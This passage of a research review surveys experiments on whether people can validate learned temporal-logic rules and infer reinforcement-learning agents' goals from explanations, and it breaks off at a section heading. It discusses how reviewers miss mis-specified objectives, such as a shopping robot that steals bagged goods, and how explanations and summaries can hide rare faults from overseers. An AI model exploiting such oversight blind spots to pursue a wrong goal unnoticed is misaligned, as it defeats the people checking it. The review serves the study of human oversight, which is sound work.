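Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the project reported in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Over two years, the team surveyed three classes of students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who already knew the notation. The questions had known answers, and participants were not asked to look for faults in a machine. In the later rounds, students made errors 23 to 24 per cent of the time when translating formulas into English, and researchers 15 per cent. Both did worse when writing a formula from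 an English sentence, with error rates of 47 per cent for students and 28 per cent for researchers.

Some of the errors recurred so often that they point to misunderstandings rather than slips. One was to supply an "always" that the formula does not contain. Suppose the shopping robot has learned its rule against theft without the G:

¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

Without the G ("always"), the formula applies only to the first moment, when the robot has just entered the shop and is carrying nothing. The robot can satisfy the formula and still steal afterwards. A reader who mentally fills in the missing "always" mistakes the formula for the rule the designers wanted and approves it.

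Another common error concerned "until". The formula ¬leave U bought requires the robot to buy something eventually, but many people think a robot that never buys anything and never leaves would also satisfy it. Half of the class of 57 made this kind of mistake when translating into English, and so did 9 of the class of 11. A reader who made this mistake would not realise that the rule requires the robot to buy something even when its owner sent it only to compare prices. The plain English version, "the robot stays until it has bought something", can be read either way.

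A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, gives error rates for several tasks side by side. Its expert participants were attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic and probably some of their colleagues. The beginners had a textbook but had not yet attended a lecture on the subject.

| Share of answers that were wrong | Trained students (22) | Experts (24) | Beginners (31) |
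|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sequence obeys a formula | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| Describing a formula in English | 16% | 20% | 48% |
| Writing a formula from English | 21% | 34% | 66% |

The groups did not all answer the same questions, so the figures can't show that students outperform experts. But within each group, checking a single sequence was the easiest of these tasks. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the sequence-checking answers from the 2022 survey and found that, in all but one case, people were right significantly more often than wrong. The exception involved sequences that broke the formula. This resembles the affirmation bias, but the evidence is slight.

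The misunderstandings persist even with practice. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report on a free online tutor that about 254 people had used by April 2025. Of their 2,261 answers, 23 per cent were wrong, and the most common cause was again a mistake about where an "always" applies. The users were learners, and the tutor gives people more questions on their weak points, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a practised reader would go wrong.

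Older studies used Z, a notation for specifying what a computer program must do. Z uses the same "if", "and" and "not" as temporal logic, though it is not a temporal logic itself. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot ran four experiments in the 1990s with 120 people who knew Z and had some training in logic, reported in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*. In the experiment on "if" statements, half of the 40 participants reasoned about colours and shapes, and half about realistic systems such as a nuclear reactor. Nearly everyone (98 per cent) could apply a rule in the forward direction. For example, given the rule that if the coolant is too hot, the status is not "OK", and told that the coolant is too hot, they could conclude that the status is not "OK". Only 73 per cent avoided the mistake of concluding that if the coolant is not too hot, the status must be "OK". That does not follow,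 because something else may have gone wrong.

A person who validates a learned rule has to notice this kind of gap. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) found a similar weakness in 25 students near the end of a course on the Z notation. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of questions about symbols, 79 per cent of those about "if" statements, 66 per cent of those with one "if" inside another, and 63 per cent of those about operations that did not cover every situation. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer took the scores as evidence that their students knew the notation well enough. Siu and colleagues reply that the students did best at recognising symbols, which is the least demanding part.

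Vinter and colleagues also noticed that people tended to make the same errors. In a pilot study, every participant mistranslated one simple piece of a specification in the same way. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If five reviewers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a mistake, at least one would catch it 83 per cent of the time. But if all five share the misunderstanding that hides the mistake, they are no more likely to catch it than one reviewer would be.

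### When a language model puts the rule into words

The age of these studies matters less than usual because they tested human reasoning, not a particular machine. But language models can now translate between formulas and fluent English, whereas older automatic translations could be harder to understand than the formula. Prasad and colleagues' tutor, which uses fixed patterns, turned one short formula into "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", and they acknowledge that such phrasing is confusing.

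Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to turn 15 requirements into formulas and to explain each formula briefly for non-specialists. They hope that non-specialists can then check whether a formula matches what they meant. They studied how accurately and consistently the models translate, and judged the formulas by hand themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a lay reader of the explanations would notice a wrong formula.

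In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in a specification language read machine-written specifications of computer programs. They rated how much the specifications helped them understand each program and how well they captured what it was meant to do. The students rated them about as highly as reference specifications. This is an encouraging sign that the specifications are readable, but when readers tend to approve of what they read, high ratings are weak evidence that they can find faults.

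A translator can also introduce mistakes. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) presents a system that turns English descriptions of programs into formulas. With one model, it succeeded on 89.7 per cent of its main test set, but it did worse on misleading or incorrect descriptions because language models tended to write formulas that looked valid. If they have the same tendency when they translate a learned rule into English, they may hide the mistake the reader needs to see. The paper does not test this. A simple experiment would be to seed faults in rules, give people English versions written by either a model or a careful human, and compare how often they detect the faults.

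### Would better conditions help?

The capture-the-flag experiments were arguably too harsh a test, because the participants were mostly novices who spent a single session on an unfamiliar game. A shop manager reading rules for a shopping robot knows a lot about how people steal, and might think of exceptions that a volunteer looking at coloured shapes on a grid would miss. Hurley and colleagues accept that the setting was abstract, and would like to test people who know the subject matter. They also note that the benefits of active learning, the classroom method behind their path drawing, usually appear over a semester or more. Among Vinter and colleagues' participants, those with longer experience of Z tended to give more correct answers (a correlation of 0.41).

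Familiar subject matter can also mislead people. In Vinter and colleagues' experiment on "if" statements, people were right 90 per cent of the time with realistic material and 79 per cent with abstract material. But people given realistic material also showed signs of belief bias, accepting a conclusion because it fitted what they already thought. On many tasks in the other three experiments, people given abstract material did better. A manager who knows that customers must pay may read that requirement into a rule that lacks it.

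When a desired outcome can be written as a formula, software can check whether every permitted path achieves it, so specialists in formal methods could object that nobody should validate rules by eye. "Blue wins" is easy to write as a formula. Hurley and colleagues chose it so that each question would have a definite answer, and used it as a stand-in for wishes that are hard to formalise, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". People are needed to check rules against those wishes. If they struggle when the wish is simple and fully stated, there is little reason to expect them to do better when it is vague.

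More teaching might still help, depending on what it teaches. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) argue that the core ideas of temporal logic are easy to grasp, and present a browser game they built in which players cast spells by making formulas true. They describe the game's design but do not report a test of what players learn. The spell cards leave out "until", which caused so much trouble in the surveys, and players only have to build one sequence that satisfies a formula. Hurley and colleagues' participants practised much the same skill without clearly improving at validation. Lay people can also use temporal logic to ask questions, as they did with ASQ-IT, a tool that finds clips of an agent's behaviour matching a query. Both the game and ASQ-IT let people work with particular behaviours without having to consider everything a rule permits.

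To help people validate a written rule, Siu and colleagues suggest showing examples of permitted behaviour next to it, so that a person can ask whether they would want the robot to do this. This would work well for the rule "F[0,4] flag", since a route picked at random has an 11 in 12 chance of crossing the guard's square. It works badly when harmful routes are rare. If one permitted route in a thousand is harmful, 20 random examples will include no harmful routes about 98 per cent of the time, and the reader will be wrongly reassured.

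In their other format, people pick the valid rule from several. This removes the effect of a general inclination to approve, but it forces people to choose a rule even if none is valid. A machine that proposes several rules from the same examples may repeat the same mistake in all of them, and a person would then endorse a faulty rule. An option to reject the whole list would avoid this, but it would also let the inclination to approve affect the results again.

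Hurley and colleagues propose that software should look for edge cases, in which a robot obeys the rule but defeats its purpose. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who find such cases for a living, would do better than logicians. Signal temporal logic could help the software because it can measure by how much a path satisfies a rule, as well as whether it does. For example, if a rule requires a robot to stay at least two metres from cyclists, a path that passes at exactly two metres only just complies. The software could show a person a varied set of such paths.

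That should help when a learned rule sets a limit in slightly the wrong place, but it is less promising when the rule is about the wrong thing. If the shopping robot has learned "bagged" instead of "bought", stealing a bagged watch satisfies the rule by as wide a margin as buying one. Anyone who saw the theft would recognise it, but a search for cases that narrowly pass would not single it out.

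## Whether people can work out what a machine is pursuing

Most agents that learn from reward don't produce a list of the rules they have learned, so people have to infer the goal from less direct evidence, such as a clip of the agent's behaviour or a picture of what influenced its last move. People who argue for explanations assume that this is possible. In experiments, how well people did depended heavily on the kind of explanation, and those who were wrong were often sure of their answers.

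### Four goals for Ms. Pacman

In 2025 Towers and colleagues tested this with the arcade game Ms. Pacman. The player steers a character round a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the character can then eat them too. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward function:

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
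- Survive: +0.5 for every moment without losing a life.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every moment alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

One hundred people, recruited online, looked at scenes from the game. Each scene came with an explanation of one agent's decision, and they picked that agent's goal from the list of four. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

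- Clips showed what the agent had done in a similar scene during training.
- Reward forecasts described, in a chart and a sentence, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 moments.
- Next-action descriptions stated the agent's next move.
- Highlighted inputs marked the parts of the screen that most influenced that move.

No group worked without explanations, so the baseline is guessing, which would give 25 per cent accuracy. About a quarter of the questions concerned the agent that tried to die, but the researchers asked people to name goals rather than look for faults. The table gives accuracy for each kind of explanation. It also separates answers marked "confident" or "very confident" from the rest, using the published accuracy at each level of confidence.

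| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers (of 400) | Confident answers that were correct | Other answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 46% |
| Reward forecasts | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 34% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 30% |
| Highlighted inputs | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 22% |

Across all four kinds, people were confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 326 of those (38 per cent) were correct, so a third of all answers were both confident and wrong. Of the answers they were less sure about, 31 per cent were correct. Confidence was somewhat useful as a guide to accuracy when people had seen clips, and almost useless otherwise. Because the experiment had no comparison group, it can't show whether the explanations caused that confidence.

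Users' ratings would also have given a developer little help in choosing between the two kinds of explanation. Clips led to nearly twice as many correct answers as next-action descriptions, but people rated their understanding almost the same, at 3.56 for clips and 3.50 for descriptions on a five-point scale.

Highlighted inputs misled people in a consistent way, and the most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that influence a network are not the ones people expect to matter for the same goal. A highlight also shows only that something affected the move. If a ghost is highlighted, the agent may have been chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught.

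Clips had a different weakness, because agents with different goals can behave alike. An agent crossing the maze to reach a pill also eats dots on the way. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers were "pills and ghosts" and only 41 were "dots".

These results may understate what people can do. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The typical participant finished the survey in 14 minutes. The agents also sometimes made poor moves, which made their goals harder to infer from their behaviour. However, people who knew the game well, or had studied AI, did not do clearly better than the others.

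### A goal that no sensible player would have

"Lose a life" is the goal in the experiment closest to a mistaken objective, because no player wants it. If we treat picking it as judging the agent faulty, we can calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each kind of explanation from the answer counts that Towers and colleagues published.

| Explanation | Picked "lose a life" when it was the goal | Picked it when it was not |
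|---|---|---|
| Clips | 45% | 10% |
| Reward forecasts | 50% | 8% |
| Next action | 26% | 20% |
| Highlighted inputs | 16% | 20% |

Clips and forecasts let people tell this agent from the others to a useful degree, though people still missed it about half the time. Descriptions of an agent's next action barely helped. When people saw highlighted inputs, they chose "lose a life" slightly less often when it was the right answer than when it was a wrong one.

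People may have missed goals partly because they are slow to consider ones that make no sense to them. Towers and colleagues suspect something like this because people with next-action descriptions preferred to answer "survive" or "eat dots". Over the whole experiment, "lose a life" was chosen least often, 311 times, compared with 408 to 455 times for each of the other answers.

The evidence that people are especially reluctant to choose the absurd goal is weaker than that total suggests. People's assumptions should show most clearly when they have little to go on, as with next actions and highlighted inputs. In those 800 answers, they chose "survive" 251 times, "eat dots" 223 times, "eat energy pills and ghosts" 165 times and "lose a life" 161 times. They chose the reasonable goal of eating energy pills and ghosts about as rarely as the absurd goal of losing a life. This looks more like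 people falling back on the game's obvious aims, which would make them less likely to choose any unusual goal, sensible or not.

Listing the absurd goal in the survey also made it much easier to think of. Other experiments have given people similar help. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers told participants which features a robot's reward depended on and left them to infer only the weights from demonstrations. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), 191 people watched examples of a robot's behaviour and then picked the path it would take in new surroundings. There were two possible goals, and the researchers screened out inattentive participants by asking what those goals were. A shop owner whose robot has learned "bagged" instead of "bought" has no such list to suggest "bagged" as a possibility.

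Reward forecasts did best on this goal because it was the only one of the four with negative rewards. Anyone who noticed a negative reward in the forecast could pick "lose a life" without understanding anything else. On the other three goals, people who saw forecasts were right 30 per cent of the time. To tell those goals apart, they had to know how often each kind of reward arrives (a dot every few moments, a pill or ghost much less often), and few managed it.

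The minus sign came from how the researchers happened to write the reward. They could have produced an agent that tried to die just as quickly by giving it +1 for losing a life. Agents of this type give less weight to later rewards. If each moment of waiting takes off 1 per cent, a life lost after 10 moments is worth 0.90 and a life lost after 100 is worth 0.37, so the agent would still rush towards the ghosts. Its forecast would show one positive reward in the near future, much like the forecast of an agent about to eat a pill. Negative forecasts are also common in machines that work as intended. For example, a delivery robot that loses a point for every second on the road would forecast negative rewards throughout its working day.

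### Breaking the reward into labelled parts

A forecast of "+1 in three moments" leaves open what the reward is for. Reward decomposition fills that gap. An agent of this kind normally computes one number for each action, written Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate number for each type of reward c, and adds them up to choose its action:

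Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a driving agent estimates that speeding up will earn 12 points and moving right will earn 10. These totals show only which action it will take. If the 12 points are 9 for speed, 1 for lane changes and 2 for being in the right-hand lane, and the 10 points are 2, 3 and 5 for the same things, a reader can see that the agent chose to speed up because of the points for speed. Researchers show these parts as a row of bars.

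Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested these bars on 127 people with a motorway simulation and 159 with Pacman. Some participants saw bars with still pictures, and others saw short videos without bars. Half of all participants saw situations picked by HIGHLIGHTS, a policy-summary method that selects moments when the agent's choice matters a great deal, and the other half saw a random sample. Participants then compared the reward types two at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent. All the agents worked as intended, and no participant had to look for a fault.

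People who saw the bars ranked the priorities more accurately in both games. HIGHLIGHTS helped on its own only in Pacman. The differences were plain for a motorway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which are fairly close:

| What people saw | Ranked speed above lane changes |
|---|---|
| Bars, situations from HIGHLIGHTS | 55% |
| Bars, random situations | 44% |
| Videos from HIGHLIGHTS | 26% |
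| Random videos | 18% |

Guessing among three possible answers would give 33 per cent, so the videos did not help people at all here. The good result for clips in Ms. Pacman may therefore not carry over to cases like this one, because four very different goals are easier to tell apart on video than two orderings of the same goals. Such orderings can matter, since the order of two rules determined whether the shopping robot stole.

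According to Towers and colleagues, earlier experiments also found poor performance together with high confidence. The findings of Septon and colleagues only partly fit that description. The bars improved people's answers, but these people were no more confident or satisfied than those who had watched HIGHLIGHTS videos, so they didn't realize they were doing better.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars had an advantage in this test. In Pacman, the researchers worked out each agent's true priorities partly from its Q-values, which the bars display, so participants could partly read off the answer. There was good reason to use Q-values, because someone who saw only the rewards would probably have got one agent's priorities backwards. That agent earned 1 point for a dot, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on dots because the maze is full of them.

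*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier experiment that had a more open question and happened to include a real mistake. The participants were 124 students who had not studied computer science or AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four targets each turn. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw highlighted inputs, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 turns, the students predicted the agent's choice before seeing any explanation, and at the end they described how it made decisions.

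Students who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent better than those who saw neither, and much of the improvement came from the reward bars. Predictions did not improve in the same way. At three of the turns, students with both explanations predicted worst, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had, and students with neither predicted best. At another turn, every student who had only reward bars was wrong, because the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the bars did not make obvious.

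The researchers had not planted the agent's mistake. During training it sometimes attacked at random to explore, so it sometimes hit its own side and lost points. Its forecasts still included those losses after the random attacks had stopped. It therefore predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia. Eight of the 124 students mentioned it, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half the students had seen the bars, so roughly one in eight of those who had this evidence reported the fault.

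Some of the others may have noticed the fault without writing it down, since the researchers had asked them to describe the agent's method, not list its defects. The fault was also subtle, and lay in the agent's forecasts rather than its reward function. But describing the agent's method is closer to an ordinary user's position than taking a multiple-choice test, and the contrast is large with Ms. Pacman, where around half of people recognised a strange goal when it was on a list and the explanation pointed to it.

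Reward decomposition also depends on someone naming the parts of the reward. Suppose the shopping robot's designers label a bar "paid for", but the robot has learned to recognise paid-for items by their bags. The bar will rise for a stolen watch in a bag, and a reader will think the robot is responding to whether items were paid for.

### Stating the reward outright

If people struggle to infer a reward function, one remedy is to tell them what it is. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) followed up Sanneman and Shah's 2021 proposal with an experiment. It compared a broad range of techniques, including direct information about the reward and abstractions, which group related features under one heading. The researchers varied the reward's complexity by changing the number of features, and used a set of tests to measure how well people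 understood it. The experiment did not include a mistake in the reward for participants to find.

When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work to understand. Direct information was effective at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. Abstractions were the next most effective. In complex settings, they reduced the workload and people rated them more favourably.

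The finding supports stating the reward plainly, but people who can read a reward function correctly may still not know how the machine will behave. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) examined four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the machine's, and found that they reflect two separate things: agreement about the features and their weights, and agreement about the resulting behaviour. The Pacman agent that was rewarded most for eating ghosts but ate dots shows how far the two can differ.

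Learned reward functions can have far more features than anyone could read, so some shortening is unavoidable. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe a way to produce abstractions automatically. Call the features X, the reward Y and the shortened description Z. The method looks for the description that maximises

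I(Y; Z) − β·I(X; Z)

Here I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information about the reward the description keeps, and I(X; Z) is how much detail about the features it contains. A larger β penalizes detail more heavily, so the description becomes coarser and groups situations with similar rewards together.

In experiments with a grid-navigation task and a colour-based collection task, workload was higher when descriptions of the reward were more detailed. People understood the reward's features and weights less well when the description lost more information. They also understood the machine's behaviour less well in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the descriptions were harder to display clearly.

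Grouping by reward could expose some mistakes. If the shopping robot values a stolen watch as highly as a bought one, the method will tend to put both in the same group, and a reader may ask why. A person grouping the features by hand might have separated them. The method could easily miss mistakes that appear only in rare situations, because both quantities in the formula are averages over the situations that occur, and leaving out a very rare one barely changes them. For example, a car that stops for people with dogs but not for a lone dog differs from a good car only in a rare situation, so a short description of its reward could easily omit the difference. Sanneman and colleagues tested how well people understood the reward, not whether they could find faults in it.

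### Why the next action says so little about the goal

Counterfactual explanations are meant to reveal an agent's goal through a single decision, by showing what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. If Pacman takes a long route to a pill, but would have gone straight there in an altered picture without the ghost, the viewer can infer that it was avoiding the ghost.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generated altered pictures of game scenes for three Pacman agents. One agent focused on blue ghosts, one on power pills and one on staying clear of ghosts. For each agent, all 81 participants saw five scenes with the action it chose, then picked the object that mattered most to it. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 for the 30 people who saw no altered pictures, 1.18 for the 28 who saw pictures from an older method, and 1.65 for the 23 who saw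 pictures from the new method.

The benefit may be smaller than it looks. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group. In the two groups that had altered pictures, they excluded anyone who never looked at one. This removed seven people from the group with the new method and nobody from the group without pictures, so the comparison is partly between attentive people and a group that was not screened for attention. The pictures were also often inaccurate. Depending on the agent, only 46 to 59 per cent of those from the new method would have led it to take the action named in the caption.

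Participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score points, and which if they wanted to survive. The pictures made no reliable difference to these choices. Huber and colleagues point out that choosing well takes knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. Many people assume that an agent that lives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn far more points by eating blue ghosts. People may therefore identify what an agent is pursuing and still misjudge whether that agent suits their own goal.

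In a similar experiment, people became better at predicting actions without becoming better at telling goals apart. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) built a small game in which an agent has to shoot a dragon, with trees and walls in the way. One agent kept its penalties low and went round walls, while another aimed to finish quickly and knocked them down. Both agents worked properly. Of the 121 participants, 63 saw counterfactuals from a new method, which picks situations that the agent could easily reach from its current one. The other 58 saw counterfactuals from the method of Huber and colleagues. There was no control group without counterfactuals.

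| | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the agent's action | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| Correct choice between the thrifty and the hasty agent | 53.2% | 58.6% |

The difference in predictions is statistically reliable, but the difference in choices is not. People could predict three actions out of four, yet they picked the agent that would save them money at close to the 50 per cent rate expected from guessing between two agents.

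People can do well on prediction tests without knowing an agent's goal, because they can rely on what most goals have in common, such as not walking into obstacles. If two agents act the same in eight situations out of ten, a person who mistakes one for the other can still predict 80 per cent of its actions. Gajcin and Dusparic's two agents behaved much alike except when they met a wall. In nine of the 20 scenes that Towers and colleagues used, agents with different goals had the same best move.

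Several moves can identify a goal much better than one. Suppose four goals are equally likely. If all four call for the same move, seeing it leaves the probability of each at 25 per cent. If the move is twice as likely under the true goal as under each of the others, a perfect reasoner raises the probability of the true goal to 2/(2 + 3), or 40 per cent. After five such moves, each counting as separate evidence, the probability is 32/(32 + 3), or 91 per cent. A clip contains many moves, which is probably why clips worked best in Ms. Pacman. People given next-action descriptions had to imagine the rest of the game for each possible goal. Those who answered correctly tended to take longer, which suggests that some tried to do this.

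An agent's behaviour over time can convey its aim when the possible aims are very different, and labelled parts of the reward can convey priorities that are hard to see in behaviour. Nobody has compared these two kinds of explanation using a mistaken objective that participants had to discover for themselves. All of these experiments used small networks playing simple games, and no one appears to have repeated them with agents built on current language models. Newer work still focuses largely on predicting behaviour. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a system that explains agents through a learned model of causes and effects. In its study, experts predicted an agent's behaviour and commented on their trust in it. They found the explanations useful, but the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

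A single action can be very informative if the situation is one where the possible goals call for different moves. For the thrifty and hasty agents, that means a wall, and for the shopping robot it means a shop with free bags by the door. The trouble is finding such a situation without already suspecting the mistake. HIGHLIGHTS won't necessarily find it. In its basic form, it scores the importance of a situation s as the gap between the best and worst actions by the agent's own estimate:

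I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

A car that has learned to stop only for people with dogs rates braking and driving on almost equally when a lone dog is in the road. Because the difference is small, the summary will tend to leave that scene out, even though it is the one that would show viewers what the car has learned.

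## Whether people notice that an agent is faulty

A summary of scenes can reveal a fault by showing the machine do something wrong or by leaving something out. For example, if a driving system's list of important moments never includes a dog on its own, the system may not have learned to stop for one. In experiments, people have responded strongly to visible mistakes and much less to omissions.

How much participants knew in advance also varied. In some experiments, the researchers didn't mention a fault. In others, participants knew that one of two agents was worse, or that an agent had failed and they had to find out why. Few of the faults were wrong goals in the strict sense. The others included blind spots, sabotage and changed surroundings, which may be easier or harder to notice.

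### When nobody mentions a fault

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, showed people a machine's critical states, which are the situations where its choice of action matters most by its own estimate. Their score for a situation s compares the best action with the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

HIGHLIGHTS scores a situation by the difference in value between the best and worst actions, while the critical-state score uses the difference between the best action and the average. Suppose a car has three possible actions, with values of 10, 10 and 0 in one situation and 10, 0 and 0 in another. HIGHLIGHTS scores both situations at 10. The critical-state score is 3.3 for the first and 6.7 for the second, so it is higher when only one action is good.

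In an experiment with the game Pong, 72 people recruited online first judged whether it was critical to make a particular move in each of six situations. They generally agreed on two, both with the ball about to reach the program's paddle. Each person then saw one of several sets of critical states. Huang and colleagues had assembled the sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. One set was correct. Another included a scene in which the program moved the wrong way. A third lacked an important scene, which implied that the program would probably miss balls coming from above. A comparison group saw no scenes and read only that the program won 95 per cent of the time. The paper does not report that participants were warned that anything might be wrong.

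People who saw the wrong move trusted the program less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. Leaving out a scene had no reliable effect on any of these ratings, even though participants generally agreed that such moments were critical. People who saw the incomplete set were slightly more inclined to take over the controls, but the difference could be due to chance.

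Huang and colleagues suggest that people give a program the benefit of the doubt in such a simple game. The sets were also very short, and a person who sees one good scene has little reason to infer anything from the absence of another. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A second experiment used two driving programs, one of which had trained for less time and failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people judged both programs. Some saw ten critical states from each, some saw a one-minute recording of each, and the rest saw randomly chosen scenes. Only the people who saw critical states took over reliably more often from the worse program than from the better one. They also tended to trust the worse program less, but this difference was not reliable. They were less likely than the others to take over from either program. In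 signal detection terms, they seem to have become better at telling the programs apart and more willing to accept both.

Some of the worse program's scenes showed it treating an unimportant moment as critical, and on average its scenes came from easier traffic. These clues were visible, but people without a warning may not report less obvious ones, such as the paranoid forecasts in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game.

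### When people know that one of two agents is worse

People who are asked to compare two agents know from the question that there is a difference to find. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) used such a question in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* to test whether highlighted inputs expose an agent that has learned a stand-in. At the top of the screen in the game Breakout, they added a few pixels whose brightness indicated the move that an expert program would make. One agent trained with these hints and learned to rely on them. A control agent trained with random pixels in the same place, so it had to learn from the game itself. Both played at least as well as a typical human, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

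Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without highlighting and then with it. After each viewing they said which agent had the more robust strategy, or that they couldn't tell. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35 to 58 per cent. No group watched the videos twice without highlighting, so part of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time.

After seeing the highlights, 21 of the 31 students said that the faulty agent relied mainly on the hint pixels, but only 18 picked the control agent as more robust. At least three students therefore noticed this reliance without concluding that it made the agent less robust. The problem was also unusually easy to recognise, because coloured dots at the edge of the screen have no role in Breakout, whereas a highlighted paddle in Pong is a much less obvious sign of a fault.

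Researchers can also read too much into highlights. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from them that a strong Pong program had adapted too closely to one opponent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveys claims that papers have drawn from highlighted inputs, and marks this one as not yet tested by experiment. Blüml and colleagues' later experiments with Pong programs show how to test such a claim.

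Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained an agent to play Space Invaders that could not see its own ship. They explicitly told 60 people who were not machine learning experts that one of two agents had malfunctioning sensors. Participants watched each agent play a full game and said which was faulty. They then studied 20 explanations, each of which paired a scene with an altered version in which the agent would have acted differently, and highlighted the changes.

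Half the participants saw altered scenes that a neural network had generated. The others saw the closest match from 25 million recorded moments of play. Before answering again, all participants saw a chart of what they had said each agent was paying attention to.

| Evidence | Picked the right agent before | Picked the right agent after |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs (Greydanus and colleagues) | 11 of 31 | 18 of 31 |
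| Generated scenes (Olson and colleagues) | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Recorded scenes (Olson and colleagues) | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The gap between 27 and 14 is far too large to be due to chance. Of the people who saw generated scenes, 18 also worked out that the agent couldn't see its ship, which nobody had managed from the videos. Five people in the other group worked this out, but about four would be expected to by guessing. That group's fall from 19 to 14 may be due to chance. One passage of the paper reports a significant improvement for this group too, but that contradicts the paper's table. All 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 16 in the second group who could not pick out the faulty agent after seeing them.

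Generated scenes worked better than real scenes recorded from the game, even though the generated ones were sometimes inaccurate. The likely reason is that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's generated scenes, because nothing about the ship could affect what the agent did. Anyone looking through ten of them saw the same clue each time. In the recorded scenes the ship could be anywhere, so the clue was hard to notice among the other changes. Huber and colleagues later trained a similar blind agent and found that the ship also stayed put in pictures from their own method, but their participants judged only Pacman agents. Nobody appears to have used current systems to repeat the experiments with the planted hint, the blind agent or the hand-made critical states.

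*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of safe and unsafe agents in a much larger experiment, with 270 people in nine groups of 30. The agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while the researchers forced it to make harmful moves at risky moments. The unsafe version had no protection against this, while the safe version had one of three patches designed to keep it out of danger.

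Some participants saw two numbers for each of several risky situations, one for the agent's expected reward and one for the danger. Others saw a flow chart of the agent's overall behaviour, with or without these numbers. Participants answered questions about what each of the two agents would do, why, and whether it would succeed, then picked the safer agent.

| Explanation | Correct answers about unsafe agents | Correct answers about safe agents | Picked the safer agent | Confident in that choice |
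|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 48% | 69% | 63 of 90 | 53–72% |
| Flow chart | 60% | 74% | 76 of 90 | 43–63% |
| Flow chart with numbers | 60% | 77% | 73 of 90 | 44–62% |

The last column gives the range across the three patches. Shefin and colleagues present these results as evidence of trust, but the questions tested comprehension, and nobody rated how far they trusted an agent. Confidence is the closest measure of trust in the study. People who saw only numbers made the worst choices overall but were no less confident. With every kind of explanation, participants understood the unsafe agents less well than the safe ones, even though the unsafe agents are the ones people most need to understand.

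Nearly all the difference in how often people chose the safer agent comes from one patch, where 12 of the 30 people who saw numbers chose correctly, compared with 25 of the 30 who saw the flow chart. For the other two patches combined, the number of people who chose correctly was almost the same for all three kinds of explanation (51, 51 and 52 out of 60).

The explanations may have had little to do with that success. Everyone had already watched videos of the unprotected agent failing and the patched agent succeeding, and there was no group without explanations. The charts were also inaccurate, correctly predicting only 43 per cent of the unsafe agent's actions under attack and 32 to 34 per cent of the patched agents' actions, so participants may have relied mostly on the videos.

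### When people have to find the cause

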